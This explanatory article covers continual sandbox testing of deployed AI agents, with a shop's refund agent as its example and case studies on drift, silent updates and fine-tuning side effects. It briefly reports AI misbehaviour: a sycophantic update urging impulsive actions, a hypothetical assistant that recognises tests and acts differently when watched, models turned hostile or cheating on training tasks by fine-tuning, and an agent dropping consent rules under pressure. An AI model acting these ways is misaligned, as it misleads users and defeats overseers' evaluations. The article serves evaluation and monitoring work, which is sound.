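# Continual sandbox testing of deployed AI systems: detecting drift and behavioural change

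## What is being tested, and how its behaviour can change

Continual sandbox testing means repeatedly testing an AI system after its release, in an isolated environment where nothing the system does reaches real people, data or services. Most AI testing happens before release. Testing continues afterwards because a system that passed in January may respond differently in June, or its customers may ask for different things even if the system has not changed. Regulators also use "sandbox" to mean a scheme under which authorities supervise trials of new products, but here it means the isolated software environment.

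An AI agent that answers a shop's customers is a small example that shows most of the difficulties. The agent reads a message, looks up the order, and can then issue a refund, ask a question, decline, or pass the case to a human. It may issue a refund only when the shop's rules justify one.

### The system and its response policy

The shop's customers interact with a *deployed system*, which is a language model together with its prompt (the standing instructions it receives), settings, tools, memory, retrieved documents and filters. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. If someone at the shop edits the refund document that the agent retrieves, the deployed system changes even though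 the model stays the same.

The *operator* is whoever runs the deployed system and is responsible for it. Here that is the shop, which probably rents the model from another company. This responsibility can be legal. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a retroactive discount that the airline's chatbot had made up.

The operator wants to know the system's *response policy*, the rule by which the whole deployed system turns a situation into a response. People wrote part of that rule, such as a filter that blocks refunds above a certain amount. Training produced the rest, and nobody can read it directly from the model's weights, so the operator has to present the system with situations and observe how it responds.

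### Why one input can produce several responses

The system's output varies even when nothing has changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces this variation layer by layer, and its example is also an agent that handles refunds.

The first layer is chance that the designers put there on purpose. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known to statisticians as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

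pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four possible next moves, each simplified to a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates with 20.2%, asks with 14.2% and denies with 1.9%. With the same scores, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 86.9% and reduces that of a denial to 0.1%. Raising T to 2 reduces the probability of a lookup to 45.3% and increases that of an immediate denial to about 8%.

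A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can select a different tool. That tool returns a different result, which becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Two runs that start from the same customer message can therefore end differently, one in a refund and the other in an escalation.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top-scoring token, but it does not make the output fully repeatable. A server handles many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that differences in the last digit are enough to flip the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic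 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an engineering account of software for serving models, puts varying batch sizes first among the causes of this nondeterminism. The shop's agent may therefore answer a customer differently depending on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. Engineers can remove the effect with routines whose results do not depend on the batch, but an operator who rents a model through someone else's service usually cannot install them.

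*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the disturbance in token probabilities across several models and types of graphics processor, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests, but does not prove, that an agent will behave consistently on clear-cut requests and inconsistently on close calls, which are the ones a shop worries about.

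Other variation comes from outside the model, and no model setting affects it. The agent may retrieve a different document, use its memory of an earlier conversation, or read an order record that has changed since yesterday. The model's input then differs, even though the customer typed the same words.

A response policy assigns probabilities to responses, so an unchanged policy can refuse a refund today and grant it tomorrow. *Behavioural drift* is a change in those probabilities, and one odd response is poor evidence of it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that companies that supply models may silently put a new version behind an old name. The operator may then get a different answer to an identical prompt, but the old version could also have given that answer by chance. The operator can distinguish drift from chance only by repeating the prompt.

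Repeating each test also shows whether failures are concentrated in certain cases or spread across all of them, which an overall failure rate doesn't reveal. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 8% of disputed refund requests. It might get eight disputes in a hundred wrong every time, or it might have an 8% chance of getting any dispute wrong. In the second case, it would still handle the same dispute correctly ten times in a row about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), so ten correct results are weak evidence that it will always get that dispute right.

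### Testing in a sandbox and watching live traffic

For the shop's agent, a *sandbox* might consist of a copied order database, a simulated customer and a dummy payment service that lets the agent issue refunds without moving any money.

The operator sends *probes* into this environment, each a test input with a stated way to score the response. In one probe, a customer might say a parcel never arrived and demand a refund, while the courier's record in the copied database shows a signature. The agent fails if it issues the refund. The person, program or language model that scores the response is the *grader*. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a test from its outcome. The two can differ here, since an agent can write a polite refusal and call the refund tool anyway, or promise a refund that it never issues. A grader that reads only the conversation would get both cases wrong, so a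 short program that checks the dummy payment ledger is a better choice for this probe. Judging whether the refusal was courteous needs a human or a language model.

A *battery* is a fixed set of probes that the operator runs repeatedly. The *baseline* is the earlier version or results with which the operator compares a new run. This comparison is meaningful only if the test environment also stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal insist that a repeated run is not the same experiment unless the tester fixes or replays the databases, clocks and outside services the agent uses. If the copied order database refreshes itself overnight, the right answer to the parcel probe may be different in the morning.

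In *live monitoring*, by contrast, the operator observes how the system handles *live traffic*, the requests that real users and other systems send. These inputs are valuable because nobody chose them, so they include things no test writer thought of. But they don't come with right answers to check the system against. When a real customer says that a parcel never came, the shop may not learn whether that was true until weeks later, if ever. Anthropic lists this missing ground truth among the drawbacks of monitoring, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the same complaint from practitioners. Problems also reach users before the operator hears of them.

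In sandbox testing, testers know the correct answers and the system's mistakes harm nobody. But the system can keep scoring well on test requests that customers no longer send.

### The failure rate and what can move it

One formula ties the two methods together. Sort live requests into kinds. Let wₖ be the share of traffic that belongs to kind k, and fₖ the probability that the system fails on a request of that kind. The live failure rate is

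F = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ

or in words: for each kind of input, how often it arrives times how often the system fails on it, summed over all kinds.

At release, 90% of the shop's refund requests are routine, and the agent wrongly approves 1% of them. The other 10% are disputed, and the agent wrongly approves 8% of those. So F = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. Out of 10,000 requests, the agent wrongly approves 90 routine ones and 80 disputed ones, so almost half the failures come from the disputed 10% of requests.

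F can change when the shares w change, which is called *input shift*. Suppose a courier company starts losing parcels and disputes grow to 30% of requests. The agent handles each kind of request exactly as before, but F becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8% = 3.1%.

The failure probabilities f can move too, and they have two ingredients:

fₖ = Σᵣ π(r | k) · v(r, k)

Here π(r | k) is the probability that the system gives response r to a request of kind k, and v(r, k) is 1 if that response counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. Behavioural drift is a change in π. If an update makes the agent more accommodating, so that it wrongly approves 22% of disputed requests, and the original mix of requests is unchanged, then F = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 22%, which is again 3.1%.

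A change in v is a *requirement change*, in which the same response receives a different verdict. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and the agent has been refunding purchases between 15 and 30 days old in 14 of every 100 disputed requests. Those refunds were correct last week but now count as failures. The failure rate on disputed requests rises from 8% to 22% and, if we ignore any effect on routine requests, F again rises to 3.1%, although neither the customers nor the agent did anything new.

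| Situation | Disputed share of traffic | Failures on disputed requests | Live failure rate | Results of a fixed battery | Counts of incoming requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 8% | 1.7% | baseline | baseline |
| Input shift | 30% | 8% | 3.1% | unchanged | changed |
| Behavioural drift | 10% | 22% | 3.1% | changed | unchanged |
| Requirement change | 10% | 22% | 3.1% | changed only if the operator updates the scoring | unchanged |

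An operator who has only the live failure rate cannot tell these cases apart, though they need different remedies. Rolling back the update would not help a shop whose courier is losing parcels. The battery isolates drift because the operator keeps its inputs fixed. Under input shift, the agent still fails 1% of the routine probes and 8% of the disputed ones. For the same reason, a battery does not give the live failure rate by itself. A battery split evenly between routine and disputed probes would show a failure rate of 4.5% at release and 11.5% after the drift. To estimate F from either number, the operator needs the shares of routine and disputed requests in live traffic. Counts of incoming requests supply those shares but don't show how the agent responds.

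Drift is also a neutral term that covers both wanted and unwanted changes. If the shop had shortened its return period and updated the agent's refund document on the same day, a good agent would have changed its responses and F might have stayed at 1.7%. The battery would still have shown a difference from the baseline, but it would have been one the shop wanted.

Real changes tend to happen together, and their combined effect can then differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if disputes grew to 30%, that alone would add 1.4 percentage points to F, and so would a rise in failures on disputes to 22%. Together, the two changes raise F by 5.6 points, to 7.3%, because the additional disputes arrive when the agent has become worse at handling them. Of that increase, 2.8 points cannot be attributed to either change on its own. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) notes the same compounding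 for prediction models in general.

Econometricians have long had to divide such a remainder when they split a disparity between two groups into a part due to composition and a part due to outcomes. They use the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects to machine learning. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a solution for cases such as a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia and 70% accurate there, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. The method compares the two failure probabilities on a third, shared mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both places. If a kind of input has share p in the old mix and q in the new one, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). For the shop, the shared mix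 is 84% routine and 16% disputed requests. The agent's worse behaviour then accounts for 0.16 × 14 = 2.24 points of the increase, and the changed traffic for the other 3.36.

Those figures are less exact than they look. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared mixes would also work, and another mix would split the 5.6 points differently, though the choice had little effect on the broad conclusions of their own experiments. Their method also assumes that the model stays fixed while the world changes. Applied to a deployed system, it would not separate behavioural drift from requirement change, because both alter f.

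Another difficulty is that the operator decides what counts as a kind of input. Suppose dishonest customers learn to attach forged delivery photographs to their disputes. Disputes remain at 10% of traffic and the agent's response policy has not changed, but the disputes are harder, and the agent now wrongly approves 22% of them. Each fₖ is an average over the requests within a kind, so it can rise when the mix of those requests changes. The battery contains no forged photographs, so its results stay flat, as does the count of disputes. Only the measured live failure rate rises, and only if the shop finds out about the forgeries. The shift would have been visible in the input statistics if the shop had counted disputes with photographs separately, but it would have had to think of doing so in advance.

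## Changes found after release, and why earlier tests missed them

The shop's agent is a made-up example, but companies and researchers have documented real systems that changed after release. In the best-documented cases, the company had tested the change before releasing it.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made an early measurement in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by sending identical questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One task in the first edition of the study was to say whether a number is prime, and all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported as a complete reversal.

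In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the June version answered "composite" to almost everything, so it was bound to fail almost completely on a test made only of primes. In their view, all the versions were guessing, and the study had shown a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the fall in accuracy became smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June score supports the objection, since that version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite and did about as well as guessing, which gets about 50% when half the numbers are prime. But the March version's 84.0% is too high to be explained by guessing.

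The study's programming task matters more to an operator. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put extra quotation marks around its code, probably to display it neatly on a screen, and these stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March, so the code itself had improved. The extra marks don't matter to a person reading the answer, but they break a product that passes the answer straight to another program. A company with such a product needs a probe that runs the answer exactly as its own software would, and a second score for the cleaned-up code to show whether the fault is in the code or its formatting.

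Overall scores can also hide most of a change. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed.

Chen and colleagues got the programming result by comparing two dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time, so an operator could have run the same comparison before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) incorrectly cites the result as a change that happened without a new version.

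### OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published no figure for the size of the effect.

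The failure occurred in the review before launch. OpenAI detected the problem quickly after release. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

That review included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff and an A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' response. None of the evaluations that informed the launch tracked sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

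The A/B test also had a weakness, because OpenAI used much the same signal to train the model and to judge it. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI concedes can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also count these ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would have scored well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. If so, testing each change separately could not have shown that the finished update was acceptable.

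The earlier tests lacked a simple check for sycophancy. In each probe, a simulated user announces a rash decision, such as resigning tonight after one bad meeting, and a grader marks whether the model encourages it. Users noticed the change within days, but running fifty of these probes on the old and new versions would probably have revealed it before release. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

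### Faults outside the model

The faults that Anthropic described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) came from the servers and software that run its Claude models, not from training.

From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users were affected far more than average.

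A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third involved the drawing of tokens described earlier. New code exposed a latent bug that could remove the most probable token from the draw. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month, about three weeks after the routing error began. It deployed a fix for that error on 4 September. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

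The routing error was hard to catch in its first weeks. If an operator had sent 200 independent probes to Sonnet 4 in mid-August by the route its customers used, an average of 1.6 would have reached a wrong server, and about one such run in five would have had no misrouted probes. Even if every misrouted probe had failed, the expected failure rate would have risen by less than a percentage point. At the peak, about 32 of the 200 would have been misrouted, making the error much easier to detect.

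Probes sent to a separate copy of the model would have found nothing at either date, because the copy would not have been behind the faulty router. Anthropic's remedy was to run its evaluations continuously on its real production systems. A sandbox can do something similar if it simulates the databases and payments but reaches the model by the same route as live traffic. The stray characters were easier to detect because a short program can look for them, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process.

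Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Testing hadn't missed anything here, since Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and the company thought this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The dispute was over v, the verdict on which responses are good enough, and more probes would not have settled it.

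The second was a bug. On 26 March Anthropic released code to delete the model's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The code instead deleted it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A suitable probe would start a task, leave the session idle for more than an hour and then ask for several more steps. In a sandbox where the tester controls the clock, the tester can advance it instead of waiting.

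On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that capped the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The evaluation that showed the drop already existed, but Anthropic had not included it in the set it ran before release.

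### Changes that outsiders found

*Silent Updates* (2026) calls a change a *silent update* if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. A new safety filter or routing rule qualifies even if the model's weights stay the same. Outsiders can discover such a change only if they have results from before it.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT treats users who are sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. A second language model played the user for 20 turns, and graders marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In early October 2025 they tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to call a model. They compared the results with mid-August results for the same model name from SpiralBench,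 a public benchmark. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one. By October the balance had reversed, with a gap of the same order.

The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, a language model did the grading, and the August run was SpiralBench's own, so a difference in set-up could in principle have produced the gap. But Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for GPT-4o and found roughly the same behaviour in both months, which makes a fault in the method less likely. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the provider can switch the name they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, to a newer version without changing the name. An operator who used this name in both months may well have had two very different systems, though the result doesn't show that a fixed version drifted.

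This change was an improvement, but operators would still have wanted to know about it. An operator who had added stern instructions in August to make the model push back might have had an agent that argued with users too often by October. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when in those seven weeks or so the change happened. Running the 14 conversations every week would have narrowed it down to a few days.

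Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT chat window. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI's documentation presents these API models as a way to evaluate ChatGPT's behaviour. Tests run through the API can therefore pass or fail a system that behaves differently from the one ChatGPT users get.

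A model's web and API versions can also diverge over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave a prompt based on ethnonationalist pseudo-science scores between 10 and 92, where a high score amounts to endorsement. Two weeks later, its scores had settled between 70 and 75. The average score through the API stayed at 24.8 over the same period, so a researcher who tested only the API would have reported no change.

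Frequent testing lets an outsider date a change precisely. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) was tracking five chatbots in September 2026 when Mistral, a French AI company, moved the study's account to a new interface. The main visible change was a renamed option. But the chatbot's comments on presidential actions became about three times as long, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Mistral migrated customers in phases from 14 September, according to its release notes, so two customers asking the same question on the same day could have been using different systems.

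Chishti and colleagues also claim to have detected a silent change, but their evidence is weak. They ran 25 prompts by hand through Anthropic's web interface, three to five times each. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign that the infrastructure had changed. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure just as well.

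Chishti and colleagues' proposal for operators is more useful than their experiment. The operator writes down what the system must do, groups its probes by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and sets a separate threshold for each group. For a programming assistant, these might be a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect compliance with a data format, and no security violations. Better database code cannot make up for a new security hole. An update that misses any threshold goes to review before the operator adopts it. Chishti and colleagues admit that they set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. Operators can also hold back only the updates they are free to refuse. If the provider changes the model behind an unchanged name, the operator detects the failure only after the change has taken effect, and has to adapt its prompt or fall back on another model.

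### Side effects of fine-tuning

Operators also cause changes, often by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples). The shop might fine-tune its agent on a thousand good customer conversations to improve its tone. It would naturally test the tone afterwards, but fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce everything else the agent does, so side effects can appear in any of its behaviour.

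Kaplan collects evidence that fine-tuning can change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety training. In Kaplan's own experiments, training two small models on bad medical and financial advice also changed their behaviour outside those subjects.

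The effects vary widely, and some are small. When Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment on nine openly available models, fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.68%. Even at the higher rate, an operator who asked 100 such questions would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers. The kind of test also matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and had become misaligned in other ways. After further safety training, its answers looked fine in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

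The shop should therefore keep probes for behaviour that nobody meant to change. After the tone training, it should still check whether the agent gives out another customer's address. Some of the probes should require the agent to use its tools.

### Systems that learn or remember while in use

After each of the changes described so far, the operator still has a fixed version to test until the next change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), argues that this may not last. Today a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. The evaluation results apply to the released model because users receive the same weights that the evaluators tested. If a model updates its weights from its conversations with users, it starts to diverge from the tested version on the first day, and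 there is no natural boundary between one version and the next.

The argument is based on a hypothetical programming assistant called CodeBot. As security researchers discuss software flaws with it, CodeBot becomes better at exploiting them. It also gradually refuses fewer requests, because users object when it refuses and most of them turn out to have honest reasons. It may also learn to recognise signs of a test and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Testing it more often would not fully solve the problem, since CodeBot would learn from the tests too.

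The piece offers no data and concedes that this kind of learning has not reached the leading models at scale, but smaller systems already do it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers retrain it on users' reactions and release a new version every one and a half to two hours. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and adjusts in real time based on the results. Both systems do narrow jobs with a clear measure of success, and Behdin and colleagues chose them to argue for continual learning, so they are weak evidence of how often it goes wrong.

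OpenAI's April 2025 update is better evidence for the worry about refusals. Training on users' approval produced a model that was too eager to please, which is close to what the Oxford piece predicts for CodeBot. This happened through an ordinary update, with training and release kept separate, and OpenAI could restore the old version within days. A system that learned continuously might have changed in the same way, with no obvious version to restore.

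A system that keeps learning still has a fixed set of weights at any given moment, and whoever holds those weights can copy them. Testers can then run a battery of tests on the copy with learning switched off and discard it afterwards, so the live system learns nothing from the test. However, the results may be out of date when they arrive. By the time an eight-hour battery finished, four or five newer versions of Cursor Tab would have superseded the one tested. A clean result on the copy also doesn't show how further learning will change the system. An operator who rents a model can't use this method because they can't copy its weights.

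The Oxford piece excludes memory and document retrieval because they don't alter the weights and an operator can delete a harmful document. This reasoning is fair for repair but less helpful for detection, because a changed memory can change the system's responses. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 altered the system's behaviour just by deleting the model's notes on its own reasoning. OpenAI reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

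Memory can also make an agent behave differently with different customers. If the shop's agent remembers its customers, a regular who has won three arguments about refunds may get more lenient treatment than a new customer. Tests that always start with an empty memory cover only how the agent treats new customers. Kirgis and colleagues ran their chat-window tests in temporary chats, and list the untested influence of memory as a limitation of their study. The shop could save a sample of real memories, with customers' details removed, and run the same tests with each one loaded.

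### When a system needs little retesting

All these cases come from companies that chose to publish and researchers who happened to be looking. They show that serious changes occur but not how often, so an operator cannot use them to set a testing schedule. The record also shows a good deal of stability. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts of under 5%. Chen's team also asked two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. When the same version was asked again, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% differed between the March and June versions.

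Most of the changes described above would not have affected an operator whose system and usage stay the same. Such an operator pins the model, which means calling a dated version that the provider undertakes not to alter, and freezes the prompt, tools and documents. The system keeps no memory, and its users ask much the same things every month. Anthropic says that the Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect its API, so a company that called the same models with its own prompt and settings would have seen no change. Behdin and colleagues, who favour constant learning, accept that a fixed policy is enough where the task lies within the system's capacity, and give the example of a program that has provably solved checkers. Repeating a large test battery every night on the operator's frozen system would mostly measure random variation.

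Pinning fixes the model but not the provider's servers, and Anthropic's faults of 2025 affected customers who had changed nothing. An operator who runs an openly available model on its own machines, with the software frozen too, comes closer to a system that doesn't change. Other operators can run a small check for unannounced changes that uses few tokens, such as the one Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) propose in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, and run the full battery only when the check detects one. Even a fully frozen agent would have kept approving 30-day refunds after the shop cut its return period to 14 days.

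## Building the sandbox and choosing the test inputs

Some of the failures above would have appeared only in an environment where the tester can, for example, advance the clock, load a customer's saved memory or reach the model through the live router. The operator has to build this environment once and then keep it stable for months.

### Recording the configuration

The shop starts by recording exactly what it is testing. The record should cover every part of the deployed system, including the model's dated name, the full text of the prompt and the version of the surrounding software. Saving copies of files is safer than describing them, because once someone edits the refund policy, an entry such as "refund policy, March" no longer shows what the shop tested. The record should also cover the sandbox and the grader, since they change too.

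A record of the system under test needs to include more than the model's name. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox at Nubank, a bank whose customers in Brazil use a chat agent to ask about card deliveries and replacements. One fault the sandbox caught was a server set up without a tool-call parser, the software that recognises a tool call in the model's output and passes it on. Without the parser, an agent can choose the right tool every time, but its calls are never carried out. A record that listed only the model would be identical for the working and broken versions.

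An operator that rents a model cannot record what happens on the provider's servers, but it can save the time of each request and any version label returned with the reply. When Anthropic published the dates of its 2025 routing error, an operator with these records could have identified which of its test runs to distrust.

### Reproducing the tools and data

The agent needs the same tools in the sandbox as in live operation, with the same names, input formats and error messages. Nubank's sandbox intercepts each tool call and returns an invented result in the real tool's format. The agent still decides which tools to call and in what order. Results must stay consistent within a conversation, so a card record the agent looks up twice must not change unless the agent did something in between. Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort went into connecting the agent to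 the simulated tools, and that this connection needed continual adjustment to match the live system.

Testing with mock services doesn't test the real services behind the agent's tools. For example, the shop's payment service might sometimes take a minute to reply, leading the agent to issue the refund again. A mock service that replies instantly won't reveal the double payment.

Nubank replaces the tools that change something but may leave read-only ones live, such as a search of its knowledge base. This saves work and does little harm when a company compares two versions on the same afternoon. It is riskier for drift testing because if someone rewrites a help page on Tuesday, Wednesday's results will reflect the rewrite as well as any other changes. The shop should run its regular tests against a frozen copy of its documents, and add a run with the current documents when it wants to know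 how the agent behaves today.

The invented tool results can come from an ordinary program, old recordings or another language model. Voroshilov (2026) used a program in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, where an agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager emails quarterly results to eligible clients. The agent has six simulated tools, which search contacts, look up portfolios, fetch documents and send email. The email tool writes each message to a log and reports success, and every address uses a domain ending that cannot lead to a real mailbox. A script generates the 415 contacts from a fixed random seed, so every run can start from an identical database.

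Voroshilov made the records deliberately untidy, with consent entries without dates and fifteen duplicates that contradict each other. Even when the agent searched correctly and nobody pressured it, it emailed between one and five people per run whose eligibility the firm could not prove. A tidy database would have hidden this. The flaws in the records also affected which rule the agent dropped when a simulated manager pressed for more recipients. With one version of the database, it dropped the rule about investor classification. With another version, which differed only in its consent records, it dropped the consent rule in all fifteen runs. The shop's copied order database should therefore keep the flaws of the original.

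Recordings suit an operator that wants to rerun real cases. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay", in which a new model or prompt works through a past case and receives the same tool outputs as the old version. The operator then compares the two versions' observations and inferences at each step, and their final verdicts. The replay needs no live calls, but it fails when the new version requests data that the old one never requested. If the shop's updated agent starts checking delivery photographs, the recording won't contain any, and a reply of "not found" would penalise the more careful agent.

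A language model can invent a result for any call, which solves that problem, but the results may contradict each other or the data. The shop's agent has only a few tools, and a program that reads and writes a copy of the database will simulate them more reliably.

### Writing a fixed battery

A fixed battery starts from the rules the agent must follow. For each rule, the shop writes one case that just meets it and one that just fails it, such as a return on day 14 that the agent should accept and one on day 15 that it should refuse. Pairs like this avoid the mistake in the first GPT-4 study, which tested only prime numbers and so could not distinguish skill from a habit of always giving the same answer. Past incidents supply more cases. The battery should also include rare but serious situations, because the shop can't wait for them to come up with real customers.

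The battery needs both easy and difficult cases. An agent that starts failing clear-cut requests has almost certainly changed, but a battery of only easy cases may miss a gradual loosening that affects only borderline disputes. Testing borderline disputes will reveal that loosening earlier, although the results will have more random variation.

Alcobaça and colleagues recommend running tests that imitate the normal mix of customers separately from targeted probes. If the shop pools a realistic sample with fifty attempted frauds, the combined failure rate won't show how often the system fails with ordinary customers or how well it resists fraud.

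A fixed battery of probes makes results from January and June comparable because the inputs are the same. But the battery becomes less representative as customers start asking about products that didn't exist when the shop wrote the probes, and once the agent passes every probe, the battery can no longer show improvement. Probes can also leak into training if the shop publishes them, if the provider trains on its customers' requests, or if the shop fine-tunes the agent on conversation logs that include old test runs. The agent may then improve only on the probes.

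The shop can reduce both problems by keeping the probes private, labelling test conversations so that nobody trains on them, and replacing part of the battery every few months while leaving a core unchanged. At each replacement, it should run the old and new probes on the same version of the agent. If the agent fails 8% of the old probes and 12% of the new ones, the new probes are harder, and the shop should not count the four-point difference as drift.

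### Replaying real conversations

Replay uses recorded customer conversations as test inputs. The shop takes a conversation, removes the agent's last response and has the current agent write a new one. If the shop picks the conversations at random, the sample contains requests in roughly the proportions customers send them, including some that no test writer would have thought of.

These recordings contain names, addresses and complaints, so the shop must have the right to reuse them and must remove identifying details. Removing them can spoil the test, because an agent cannot look up an order if its number is missing. The shop has to replace the number with an invented one and add a matching order to the copied database. Like live monitoring, replay has no correct answers supplied in advance, although the shop may have found out by then whether the parcel arrived.

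OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for forecasting how a new model will behave once it is released. OpenAI researchers tested the company's own method on its own models, using data that outsiders cannot inspect.

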